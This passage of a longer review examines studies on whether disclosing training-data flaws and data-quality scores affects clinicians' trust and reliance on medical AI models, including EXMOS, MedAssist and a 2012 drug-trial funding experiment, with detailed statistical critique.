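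The hybrid group's small size may reflect a bias. If the researchers assigned the 92 volunteers about evenly, the hybrid group lost 12 or 13 people, roughly twice as many as the data-centric group and more than three times as many as the model-centric group. People who found the crowded dashboard exhausting may have quit, leaving more patient or enthusiastic people to rate it. The difference could also be due to chance, since simple random assignment often produces groups this uneven.

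Participants watched tutorial videos, explored the system and then had 15 minutes to change the training data and make the model as accurate as they could. Afterwards they rated their workload, answered questions about the system and rated how well they understood it. They also rated their trust on the four-item Cahour-Forzy scale.

The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all 70 results and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. The test's statistic, H, averages about 2 for three groups if the dashboards make no difference. A larger H indicates that the groups' ranks are further apart.

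| Measure | H | p |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trust | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Perceived understanding | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Objective understanding | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the retrained model | 10.89 | 0.004 |
| Perceived workload | 12.52 | 0.002 |

The three groups' trust scores differed less than they usually would by chance alone. In the paper's pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen data-centric user had about a 47% chance of reporting more trust than a randomly chosen model-centric user (counting ties as half). The groups were small, so the margin of error runs from about 31% to 63%. The study could therefore have missed a noticeable drop or a moderate rise in trust from putting the data's flaws on the main page.

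The scores also came after the repair task, when participants had already read about the flaws, tried to fix them and seen whether the accuracy figure went up. Someone who lost trust on reading about the zeros might have regained it after deleting them, and a single rating at the end would not show either change. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, later measured trust before and after such repairs.

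Objective understanding is an equally coarse measure. Participants answered questions about pictures of the interface, such as how many predictors the model used or what an accuracy of 82% meant (that the model should classify about 820 of 1,000 patients correctly). Seven questions were the same for everyone, and the last covered the group's own dashboard. These questions can show whether someone misread the screen, but none asked which patients the model was more likely to get wrong.

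### Better models and a higher workload

The hybrid group was the most successful at improving the model. Sixteen of its 18 members (89%) raised the accuracy above the starting level. The group also reported the highest workload and spent significantly longer on the dashboard than either of the other groups.

The hybrid group improved its models most often but did not show higher trust. If trust had closely followed the performance of each person's final model, the group should have trusted its models more. This is weak evidence against calibration, because the gains in accuracy may have been too small to affect trust. Some of the gains may also have been luck, since participants could retrain the model repeatedly and keep the version with the highest test accuracy.

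The corresponding results for the other two groups contain an error. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the 25 data-centric participants and 40% of the 27 model-centric participants improved the model, but those percentages work out to 14.8 and 10.8 people. They fit if the group sizes are swapped, giving 16 of 27 data-centric participants and 10 of 25 model-centric participants.

Either the group sizes or the percentages must have been swapped. If the percentages were, more people improved the model in the model-centric group than in the data-centric group, contrary to what the paper reports. The swap does not seem to affect the trust result, because the published trust comparisons match the stated group sizes of 25 and 27.

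Another figure probably overstates the evidence for the hybrid dashboard's advantage. The paper gives p = 0.004 for the difference in accuracy between the hybrid and data-centric groups, but recalculating it from the published test statistic and group sizes gives about 0.04. With three pairwise comparisons, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0167, so this difference would not count as significant. The hybrid group's advantage over the model-centric group would still be significant. Adding model-centric charts to the data-centric ones may have helped people repair the data, but the evidence for this is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

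Bhattacharya and colleagues infer from the lack of a significant drop in trust that the hybrid dashboard's extra workload did no harm, but their study was probably too small to detect harm.

### How many participants the study needed

The paper reports a power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. By this calculation, 17 people per group would give an 85% chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.3. All three groups were larger than that, which makes the null result on trust look more informative than it is.

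The usual measure of effect size for three groups is Cohen's f, the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores within the groups. A standard calculation for f = 0.3 gives roughly 40 people per group. This is consistent with *Sample sizes for selected values of R-squared and different numbers of groups*, a reference table from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. For a slightly larger effect, the table lists a total of 90 people for an 80% chance of detection and 117 for a 90% chance. For a slightly smaller effect, it lists 159 and 207.

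With 17 people per group, the study would have had about a 45% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With the 70 people who took part, the chance was a little under 60%. A study of this size could reliably detect only an effect close to f = 0.4, which is large by the conventions in Newsom's (2026) statistics handout. The handout gives 0.25 as a medium f and 0.3 as a medium correlation, so the researchers may have confused the two measures.

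The calculation is for a standard analysis of variance, which is usually slightly more powerful than the Kruskal-Wallis test. It also covers only differences in average trust, and changes in calibration take considerably more data to detect.

### The missing comparison group

No group used the model without explanations. Bhattacharya and colleagues justify this by citing earlier studies without a control group, which they say have shown that participants respond positively only when they see explanations. Those studies cannot show this, because they didn't observe anyone who saw no explanations.

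There are better reasons for leaving out the fourth group. It would have reduced the others to about 17 or 18 people each, and healthcare workers are hard to recruit. The researchers mainly wanted to know which explanations help people repair data, and comparing three dashboards makes sense for that purpose.

Without a comparison group that saw no explanations, we can infer little from the result H = 0.33 about whether disclosure affects trust. The test only compared the three dashboards with one another, and all of them gave users access to some information about the flaws. Suppose the average trust score was 5 out of 7 in all three groups. If people who saw no explanations would have given the model 4, all the dashboards raised trust. If they would have given it 6, all the dashboards lowered it, perhaps because the flaws alarmed people.

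Even with a group that saw no explanations, the study could not have tested calibration, because everyone started with the same flawed dataset and the same model. Researchers would also have to give some participants a sound dataset and a more accurate model, then check whether disclosure widened the difference in trust between the two models.

### What 30 healthcare workers said

The second study involved 30 new participants from the same faculty, ten for each dashboard. Each participant saw a live demonstration, explored the system for five minutes and then gave an interview. The researchers sorted the comments into themes and listed who supported each one.

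Nineteen of the 30 participants linked openness about data problems to better understanding and trust. Seven said that openness about how the data were collected would increase trust. Four of those seven were not among the 19, so 23 participants in total connected trust with some kind of information about the data.

One participant wanted to know where the data came from and how they were collected, in order to judge why abnormal values had appeared. That information is particularly relevant to this dataset because it might explain why half of the Pima women had no insulin result. It would also raise the ethical concerns that *Medical-informed machine learning* notes about how the data were collected, which no quality score covers.

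Some comments came close to the reasoning that calibrated trust requires. One participant took the many zeros as a reason to doubt the recorded values, saying that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". The next step would be to ask which predictions depended on those values, but the dashboards did not help with that.

Other comments were about repairing the data. One participant, who had just removed extreme values, said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values". Another found the system more trustworthy because changing the data gave a sense of control. These remarks suggest that fixing a problem can reassure people. They don't show what happens when a nurse learns about a problem she can't fix, as would normally be the case with a finished product.

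Thirteen participants thought that information on data problems was crucial for medical researchers but less relevant to healthcare workers. Ten of them were also among the 19 who linked transparency to understanding and trust. They apparently wanted someone to have the information without needing all of it themselves. A nurse may reasonably feel better about a model if she knows that specialists have examined its data.

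This would be a kind of trust by proxy, and it could be justified if the specialists had the power to correct or withdraw a bad model. But it would not help the nurse decide when to doubt a particular prediction. Eight of the same 13 people also wanted explanations for individual patients, as did three others. One of them wanted to use these explanations to plan a specific patient's care routine. These participants may have lacked interest in dataset problems mainly because the dashboard never connected those problems to a patient.

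Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend describing the collection process in the opening summary and moving the details of data problems to secondary screens. They argue that doctors, lead nurses and researchers need those details, but that health workers who do not make decisions don't. This would make the dashboard less tiring to use. But a nurse who uses a prediction to decide whether to send a patient for a blood test is also making a decision. She needs to know if that prediction depends on a missing insulin value, though she may not need a chart of skewed ones.

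### Higher trust and confidence?

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude from the interviews that disclosing the data's problems "allowed our users to have higher trust and confidence in the predictions". In *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, a short report on the same two studies, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023) go further and call the hybrid dashboard the most effective at "fostering trust". The questionnaire results support neither statement, because trust did not differ significantly between any two groups and the hybrid group's scores did not stand out.

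The interviews don't show whether trust rose after people saw the data's flaws, because the interviewees did not rate their trust before and after seeing them. Their comments are opinions about what affects trust and, in some cases, accounts of how they felt after using the system. Interviews could in principle reveal distinctions that the questionnaire's four ratings on a seven-point scale missed, such as trusting a developer's honesty more but the predictions less.

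The interviewers also asked about trust directly. They asked how informing healthcare experts about data problems might affect "their trust in the system", and whether the explanations could affect the participant's own trust and confidence. Though reasonable in an interview, such questions encourage people to think of an effect, and a polite volunteer who has just watched the researchers demonstrate their system will probably think of a favourable one. The 19 people who connected transparency with trust are therefore good evidence that healthcare workers value transparency, but poor evidence that their trust increased.

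Even if trust did rise, a well-informed user might have been right to trust the model less for some patients, because it was wrong about one test patient in five and its training data had serious flaws. The researchers treat higher trust and confidence as a benefit without comparing them with the model's performance for different kinds of patients.

Neither study measured overreliance or underreliance, because participants never had to accept or reject a prediction for a patient. The researchers could have shown them test records from several women, some with a genuine insulin value and some with a zero, and asked for a judgement on each woman before and after revealing the model's prediction. If the model did worse for the women with zeros, disclosure would have succeeded to the extent that it led participants to rely on the model less for those women but not for the others.

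## What happened when healthcare workers could repair the data

In EXMOS, participants rated their trust only once, after repairing the data. In a follow-up, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked about trust before and after the repair. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. All had cared for people with diabetes, and all used the hybrid dashboard with a new model trained on the same kind of flawed diabetes data.

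The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to edit the training data by hand and 37 to approve automatic corrections, so each person had only one of EXMOS's two repair screens. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

### More accurate models, but no measurable rise in trust

| | Edited by hand | Approved corrections | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% | p < 0.001 (for final accuracy) |
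| Change in trust | p = 0.79 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.90 |
| Change in objective understanding | p = 0.019 | p = 0.093 | p = 0.68 |
| Correlation between final accuracy and trust | 0.21 | 0.05 | not reported |

Editing by hand produced models with higher accuracy on the dashboard. A randomly chosen person who edited by hand had about a 77% chance of finishing with a more accurate model than a randomly chosen person from the other group. Average trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither rise was close to statistically significant. With 37 people per group, the study could have missed a small change in trust.

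Objective understanding rose significantly only among the hand editors. But a direct comparison between the groups showed no significant difference (p = 0.68), so this doesn't show that editing by hand teaches people more. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since participants had taken a similar test before the repair.

The result for perceived understanding contains an error. The paper gives p = 0.09 for the difference between the groups, but the published test statistic (263) would give a p-value far below 0.001. The paper also lists 263 as the statistic for another result, so it is probably a copying mistake.

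### The "before" ratings came after disclosure

Participants watched videos explaining the dashboard and their repair screen, then filled in the first questionnaire with both open. They could therefore have read about the outliers, the imbalance and the data-quality grade before they first rated their trust.

If learning about the flaws had already lowered a nurse's trust from 5 to 4 out of 7, the study would have recorded 4 as her starting point. It therefore measured the effect of repairing flaws that people could already see. To measure the effect of disclosure, the researchers would have needed a rating from before the dashboard appeared.

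### Did people with better models trust them more?

Each participant finished with a different model, so the researchers could check whether participants with more accurate models trusted them more. The correlation was weak and non-significant in both groups. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 for the hand editors and from about −0.3 to 0.4 for the others, which counts against a strong link between trust and accuracy but not a moderate one.

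A weak correlation between trust and accuracy could arise even if people judged their models sensibly. If most of the final models were similarly accurate, the differences may have been too small to affect trust much. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may express as much trust as another's 6. Comparing each person's change in trust with the change in their model's accuracy would have dealt with this second problem.

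A strong correlation would not have proved good calibration either. If three people's models were right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time and they expected 90%, 92% and 94%, the correlation would be perfect, but each person would overrate their model by 12 points.

Above all, the correlation is across users, but a clinician has to distinguish between patients. A nurse might know exactly which patients her model handles badly and still give it a middling overall rating. A study of a hundred such nurses could find no correlation at all.

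### Trust that follows the score

In a written answer to an open question, one participant said that the data-quality score gave them confidence in the predictions, and added, "If it's lower, I'll be more sceptical and rely on my own judgment." This person intended to calibrate their trust to the quality of the data. Some hand editors also became sceptical when their changes reduced the model's accuracy, which is reasonable.

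Others trusted the system more once the dashboard showed that data quality had improved. This may be the same habit of letting trust rise and fall with the score. The habit is a good one only if the score tracks the model's reliability, and a dataset with a high EXMOS score can still produce poor predictions. The comments also describe only what people felt or expected to do, since nobody had to accept or reject a prediction for a patient.

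Control over the data did not reassure everyone. One participant wrote that there was "too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly".

### When a repair removes real patients

Repairing data can raise trust without making predictions more reliable. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, describe filtering out anomalies by setting limits on a predictor's values. But an upper limit on insulin removes correct values from patients with a rare condition as well as typing errors.

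In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 women, 900 have ordinary insulin values, 60 have genuine but extremely high values, and 40 have mistyped values. The model is right for 80% of the first group and half of each of the other two, so its overall accuracy is 77%.

A user now sets an upper limit that removes the 100 extreme records, and the software also applies it to the test records. The displayed accuracy rises to 80% even if no prediction changes, because the dashboard counts only the 900 easier cases. The data-quality score rises too. In the earlier example of a dataset that scored 79, increasing the outlier mark from 90 to 100 would raise the overall score to 80.7 and the grade from "moderate" to "good".

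Suppose the retrained model is then used on 1,000 new patients, with the same mix of ordinary, rare and mistyped values. It does as well as before on the ordinary and mistyped cases, but it is now right for only 30% of women with very high insulin, because its training data included none.

| New patients | Right before the repair | Right after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with ordinary values | 720 | 720 |
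| 60 with genuine extreme values | 30 | 18 |
| 40 with mistyped values | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 758 (75.8%) |
| Accuracy on the dashboard | 77% | 80% |

If a clinician believed the dashboard, she would trust the model more after the repair, even though the model had got worse. For the 60 women with extreme values, she would overrate the model by 50 points, up from 27 before the repair.

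The repair could also have helped, because mistyped values can distort what a model learns. If removing them let the model get more than 12 extra ordinary patients right, its overall accuracy would improve, but it would still be worse for the women with rare values. Trust did not rise measurably in the experiment, so the example illustrates a risk that the researchers did not observe.

Keeping the test records out of the user's reach would make the dashboard more reliable, but a small test set might not reveal the damage. Among 150 test patients, about nine would have genuine extreme values, and the model would lose only about two correct predictions. A user who retrained several times and kept the best version could offset that loss by chance. As *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) explains, test data used repeatedly to choose between models no longer count as unseen.

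Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of a related mistake, choosing a model's variables using data that included the test patients' outcomes. Sharma added columns of random noise to eight datasets and found that this mistake raised the apparent AUROC by an average of 1.9 points. Participants in the repair study saw only an accuracy figure and had far fewer variables to choose from, so the mistake probably inflated their results less.

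An even more drastic repair is possible in the Pima data. A user might set the lower insulin limit just above zero to remove the impossible values. That would delete the records of 374 of the 768 women, although many of their other measurements are usable. The remaining 394 women all had an insulin test and may differ from the rest. Dropping insulin as a predictor would remove the false zeros and keep every woman in the data.

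### Peer approval, rollback and warnings

Bhattacharya and colleagues recognise that users can damage the data, and recommend several safeguards. In the EXMOS paper, they propose that individual users suggest changes and a panel of doctors, nurses or researchers approves or rejects them. An interviewee suggested this, and three others supported it. They also recommend keeping a history of changes so that users can restore any earlier version, and warning users when a change removes a substantial share of the training records. A model trained on too few records may learn the quirks of the remaining patients. In the repair study, Bhattacharya and colleagues add that AI specialists should oversee the process and that developers should test the system on representative data before wide use.

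A warning about lost records would flag the deletion of 374 women's records. It might not appear when a user removes 100 of 1,000 records, and a count alone would not show that 60 of those removed belonged to real patients with unusual values. A panel that included a diabetes specialist could notice this if it saw the deleted records as well as the new accuracy figure.

Rollback helps only if someone realises that a change was harmful, and in the example every number on the dashboard had improved. Testing on representative data that users cannot edit is the most promising safeguard, if the test includes enough rare patients and reports their results separately.

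### Adding patients instead of deleting them

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, the same research group (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) also tried the opposite repair, asking 35 healthcare workers to add artificial patients to groups that had too few real ones. The data contained 4,303 patient records with 17 predictors, and the diabetes model was initially right 93% of the time. Participants had up to 30 minutes. They chose which groups to enlarge, and a program generated new records resembling the real ones. They could then edit or remove implausible patients before retraining the model.

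Their main aim was to raise the representation rate, which is the size of a group divided by the size of the largest group. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild condition and 150 with a moderate one, the moderate group's rate is 0.3. The dashboard also showed the model's accuracy for each group, which could help a clinician decide when to doubt a prediction. But participants rated only their overall trust in the model, before and after the task, so we can't tell from the study whether they came to trust it more for some groups than for others.

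Average trust rose by about 7% (p = 0.009). The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise. A two-sided test would give about 0.02, which is still significant.

The choice of test matters more when the results are split by experience. Trust rose clearly among the nine participants with more than five years' experience of diabetes care. For the 15 with the least experience, the paper gives p = 0.97, which in a one-sided test for a rise means that trust fell, not that it stayed the same. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the fall could be due to chance but deserves attention.

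The accuracy of the final models did not differ significantly between experience levels (p = 0.94), so it cannot easily explain why trust rose at one level and apparently fell at another. The most experienced participants did more to even out the groups in the data, and people who achieved higher representation rates tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.40). A more favourable explanation is that they may have been responding to better predictions for small groups, which might not show in overall accuracy. To test this, researchers would need to compare trust with each model's accuracy for those groups.

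The study also gives a practical reason not to base trust on the data-quality score. Twenty-four of the 35 participants improved the model's accuracy and nobody reduced it, but the average quality score fell significantly, mainly because some predictors had become more closely related, which counts as a fault in the scoring. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that participants had made the artificial patients more realistic, for example by correcting records that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure. Someone who trusted the model less because the score had dropped would have been reacting to a likely improvement in the data.

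### Whether taking part raises trust

The debiasing study had no comparison group, so the rise in trust could have come from repairing the data, from seeing the model's accuracy for each group, or from spending half an hour with the system. Experiments outside medicine suggest that the last explanation is plausible.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 online workers checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs, and some also corrected its mistakes. On average, they thought it became less accurate over three rounds. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether a system could tell history textbooks from computer science ones. They thought it became more accurate, including those who gave it no feedback.

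Giving more detailed feedback had no significant effect on trust ratings in any of the three experiments. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), correcting a system lowered people's trust in it, whether or not its accuracy improved. Trust may have fallen because people best remembered the mistakes they had spent time fixing.

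These participants were not clinicians, and their tasks were much simpler than repairing medical records. But their impressions of accuracy changed within sessions averaging 11 to 24 minutes, even though the accuracy stayed the same. To isolate the effect of repair, a future study could give some healthcare workers the same dashboard for the same length of time without letting them change the data.

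## Physicians told about training data or about the quality of a drug trial

Clinicians can rarely repair the training data of a finished product, so disclosure usually means giving them something to read. Two randomised experiments with practising US physicians tested how such reading affects their confidence. In one, a longer description of an AI tool made no clear difference. In the other, physicians had more confidence in rigorous drug trials than in weak ones, but they also had less confidence in industry-funded trials, regardless of rigour.

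### Five or ten sentences about MedAssist

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 family doctors and internists about a fictional tool called MedAssist. The preprint appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from May 2023 to January 2024. Only 80 of the physicians (19%) had then used AI in their practice, and 49 (12%) called themselves quite or extremely familiar with it. Physicians today may know better what to look for in a description of training data. The researchers invited 10,000 physicians, so the 420 who responded may also be unusually interested in the subject.

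The survey had three steps, each followed by questions. Physicians first read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either ADHD or depression and judged whether she was a good candidate for an ADHD assessment or an antidepressant. They then read a five- or ten-sentence description of MedAssist. Finally, they saw its recommendation either to treat her (by referral or prescription) or not to, and made their final decision.

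The study's protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, 2024), describes how a computer chose which version each physician saw. It grouped physicians by their answer to a key question in the previous step, then assigned the next version that had so far gone to fewer people with a probability of two in three. This kept the groups balanced, so that physicians who thought the patient was a good candidate, for example, were about as likely to get the short description as the long one.

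Both descriptions explained how the hospital used MedAssist, how to operate it and which patient records it drew on. The longer one added where the tool was developed and trained, what data it was trained on, and its AUC (also called AUROC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A model with an AUC of 0.85 would rank 85% of such pairs correctly. Like the data-quality score in EXMOS, the AUC is not the chance that a particular recommendation is right.

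### A small rise in confidence that may be chance

Physicians rated three main statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Effect of the longer description | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident in this decision" | +0.144 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| MedAssist's result improved my confidence in my final decision | −0.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
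| MedAssist improved the care I could provide | +0.040 | 0.342 | 0.513 |

None of the effects was significant after correction. This null result is more informative than the one in EXMOS because the groups were much larger. The published figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.2 points for the two statements about MedAssist. The longer description could have changed the average ratings slightly, but probably not by much more than a quarter of a point.

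The rise of 0.144 in the first row is weak evidence. It is the largest of three results, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one will look significant by chance. Kim and colleagues corrected for this, which tripled the smallest p-value. Their tests were also one-sided, and an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.048 before correction and 0.14 after.

A one-sided test is easier to defend if the researchers predicted the direction in advance. In the 2024 protocol, the researchers predicted that more information would improve the attitudes of physicians with more exposure to AI and would have a negative effect or none on the others. They predicted a rise for physicians in general in the preprint, but not in the protocol. The difference predicted in the protocol did not appear either. For the statement about care, the estimated effect of the longer description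 was 0.225 points lower among physicians with prior exposure than among the rest, although this could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the first statement is another reason for caution, because it concerns the physician's own decision, and someone who had just overruled MedAssist could strongly agree with it. If the longer description had made physicians more confident by increasing their trust in the tool, agreement with the second statement should also have risen, but it did not.

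Prior exposure to AI had a clearer association with the ratings. Physicians who had used AI, or knew it well, agreed more that MedAssist had improved their confidence (by 0.274 points) and their care (by 0.350). The preprint's abstract gives corrected p-values of 0.042 and 0.006, exactly double the 0.021 and 0.003 in its table, probably because the abstract's values come from two-sided tests. The results are significant either way, but the researchers did not assign exposure to AI, and physicians who already liked such tools may have sought them out.

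### The recommendation mattered more than the description

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, analysed the decisions of the same 420 physicians. The amount of information physicians received about MedAssist did not affect their decisions, but its recommendation did. Among physicians who had not thought the patient a good candidate for treatment, 67% decided to treat her after MedAssist recommended treatment, compared with 18% after it recommended against treatment. Among those who had thought her a good candidate, 22% changed their minds after MedAssist recommended against treatment, compared with 5% after it recommended treatment.

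The 67% may overstate how many physicians reversed a firm opinion. The protocol groups "neither disagree nor agree" with the negative answers, so if Ryan and colleagues did the same, some of these physicians were undecided at first. Still, only 27% of the physicians in this group said they would have decided differently without MedAssist. Many apparently did not notice or did not want to admit its influence, so a questionnaire alone would have missed much of their reliance.

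Ryan and colleagues suggest that the recommendation may have overwhelmed any effect of the information. That could explain the final decisions, but not the ratings from the second step, which physicians gave after reading the description but before seeing a recommendation. Those ratings did not differ either, even on whether physicians trusted MedAssist to be consistent for all patients.

Physicians did respond to other details. Those deciding on a prescription trusted MedAssist's consistency 0.21 points less than those deciding on a referral, and said they relied more on their own examination. Kim and colleagues had expected more scepticism about prescriptions because prescriptions carry a higher risk. These results are tentative because they come from about a dozen exploratory comparisons with no correction for multiple testing, but they count against the idea that participants simply clicked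 through the survey.

### Why the survey could not show calibration

Even a large effect on confidence would not have shown whether trust had become better calibrated. The researchers disclosed provenance in the longer description but did not present any of it as a flaw. A physician who learns where developers trained a tool still has to work out whether this is a problem for a 33-year-old woman in the physician's practice. Not reacting may be sensible if nothing in the description seems relevant to the patient.

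The description also combined three facts, so a reassuring AUC and a worrying account of the training data could have cancelled each other out in the average rating. Researchers could test this by varying each fact separately, for example by pairing the same training data with a high AUC for some physicians and a low one for others.

The researchers also did not specify whether the fictional patient would benefit from treatment, so nobody can say whether the physicians who followed MedAssist were right to do so. Each physician judged only one patient and one tool.

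### More information made patients more comfortable

Members of the same team had earlier run a pilot in which people played patients (Kim, Ryan and Kim, 2025, *Assessing the impact of information on patient attitudes*). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants read about a health problem and an AI tool used in their care. The researchers varied how detailed the explanation was, what result the tool gave and whether the physician agreed with it.

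Participants who received more detail were more comfortable with the tool and more confident in its use. They also had a higher opinion of the physician's final decision, though this effect depended on the tool's result and whether the physician agreed with it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra information may have less immediate effect on physicians because they already deal with too many alerts and records. Alternatively, patients may have taken the detail as a sign of openness, while physicians looked for facts that would affect their decision and found few. The two surveys used different people, questions and scenarios, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

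The patients' reaction more closely fits the worry that disclosure only raises confidence. They had little reason to feel safer unless the added details were good news about the tool's performance.

### Strong and weak trials of invented drugs

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave physicians abstracts of drug trials, a kind of evidence they had learned to judge. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, they wrote these abstracts about three fictional drugs: "lampytinib" for high cholesterol, "bondaglutaraz" for diabetes and "provasinab" for angina. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 269 of the 503 board-certified internists they approached (53%) took part, a far higher response rate than in the MedAssist survey.

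Each drug had a high-, a medium- and a low-rigour trial. The levels differed in features such as randomisation, blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who is taking the drug), sample size, dropout rates and length of follow-up (NEJM, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, 2012). Each abstract's funding disclosure named either no funder, the US government's medical research agency (the National Institutes of Health, or NIH), or a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest.

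These variations made 27 abstracts. Each internist read three, which together covered every drug, every level of rigour and every kind of disclosure. All the trials reported statistically significant benefits of similar size, so better results could not explain a difference in willingness to prescribe. The equivalent for a prediction model would be to give clinicians the same recommendation with better or worse data behind it.

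The internists distinguished well between the trials. Kesselheim and colleagues report their willingness to prescribe as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio below 1 means that the internists were less willing to prescribe. Compared with a medium-rigour trial, the odds ratio was 3.07 for a high-rigour trial and 0.64 for a low-rigour one. For industry funding, it was 0.68 compared with no funding statement (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94) and 0.52 compared with NIH funding.

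If we assume that half the internists would prescribe a drug after reading a medium-rigour trial with no funding statement, the other percentages follow from the odds ratios.

| Rigour of the trial | Would prescribe, no funding statement | Would prescribe, industry funding |
|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 68% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% |
| Low | 39% | 30% |

On these figures, the internists rewarded a strong design more than they penalised a weak one. Moving from medium to high rigour adds 25 points, while moving from medium to low takes away 11. Even with low rigour, 39% would still prescribe. Whether that is too many depends on how often low-rigour trials are wrong and what else a doctor could offer the patient, which cannot be determined from a study of invented drugs.

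In the table, an industry-funded trial of high rigour still persuaded far more internists than a medium-rigour trial with no funding statement, so the internists did not judge the trials by funding alone.

### The same discount for good trials and bad ones

In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2012), Kesselheim said that physicians marked down industry-funded research by a similar amount whether its quality was high or low. The odds that an internist would consider a trial highly rigorous were 37% lower when the abstract disclosed industry funding than when it named no funder, even though the trial design was the same. A prominent warning about a model's missing values might similarly make clinicians think worse of sound parts of the model.

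Kesselheim and colleagues think a trial's credibility should depend primarily on its rigour, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. A sponsor has more room to influence an unblinded trial with poor controls than a large double-blind one, so on this view physicians should discount a trial less for its funding the more rigorous it is. Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that physicians who apply the same discount to every trial may ignore good evidence, and that patients may then miss out on useful drugs.

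David Gorski, a surgeon who wrote about the experiment for the blog Science-Based Medicine, was less worried. He pointed out that even the best-designed trials can mislead if a company publishes only the favourable ones, and that nobody could detect this from a single abstract. He also cited evidence that industry trials are often at least as well designed as others, and concluded that the internists were about right or perhaps slightly too sceptical.

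The disagreement is about whether a physician can learn anything from a trial's funding that she cannot learn from its methods. If she can, trusting a trial less because of its funding can be well calibrated at every level of rigour. By the same reasoning, clinicians who learn of a flaw in a model's data should lower their trust in all its predictions equally only if the flaw affects all patients to the same degree.

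The study's design may also partly explain the internists' reaction to funding. The NEJM commentary states that participants knew the study was about funding disclosure, but according to Science-Based Medicine, the invitation mentioned only how physicians make prescribing decisions. Even so, each internist saw all three kinds of disclosure in quick succession, which probably drew attention to them. Anyone who guessed the purpose may have tried to appear properly sceptical.

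Later trials found less of an effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) gave French general practitioners abstracts of real industry-funded trials, and found no evidence that disclosing the funding had a large impact on their confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable and relevant with and without a disclosure of industry funding, even though they were critical of the industry. The evidence that physicians trust a trial less when industry funds it is therefore mixed, and the 2012 result for rigour is more useful for disclosing data-quality problems.

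### Why physicians reacted to trials but not to MedAssist

An obvious difference is that doctors learn in medical school why an unblinded trial can mislead, and they read trials throughout their careers, but few learn how to judge a model's training data. When they hear that developers trained a tool at a particular hospital, they may not see how that bears on whether to use it.

The MedAssist survey partly tests this explanation. If familiarity matters, physicians with prior exposure to AI should have made more use of the longer description, but they did not measurably do so. This is only slight evidence against the role of familiarity, because a single use of AI in clinical practice was enough to count as exposure, and someone can use a tool for years without learning to evaluate its data.

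The content of the disclosures also differed. A low-rigour abstract contained weaknesses that a trained reader could find, such as a lack of blinding. The longer MedAssist description was a neutral account of the tool's origins and performance. If it had disclosed that the training data included almost no women under 40, the physicians would have had a concrete reason to doubt a recommendation for this patient. This matters for AI labels aimed at clinicians, which can list a dataset's origins but omit its flaws.

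Most importantly for calibration, the 2012 experiment varied the quality of the evidence. Internists read about a strong, a medium and a weak trial and could compare them, so the researchers could check whether confidence rose with rigour. The MedAssist survey varied only the amount of information about the tool and kept its quality the same, so it could not show whether trust tracked quality.

The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. They also measured intentions in fictional cases. An internist who says she would not prescribe a drug after a weak trial may still prescribe it when a patient asks for it and the alternatives have failed.

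A better test of data disclosure would use the 2012 design. Each physician could judge several patients using tools that give the same recommendation but were trained on different data. One tool's data might include many patients like the one being judged, another's might include few, and a third's might lack half the values for an important measurement. Researchers could give some physicians a plain description of each dataset and others an explicit statement of its weakness, which would show whether physicians disregard flaws or fail to recognise them. With real tools whose error rates were known for each kind of patient, researchers could also check whether physicians discounted each recommendation by the right amount.

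## Experiments outside medicine on disclosing training data and data quality

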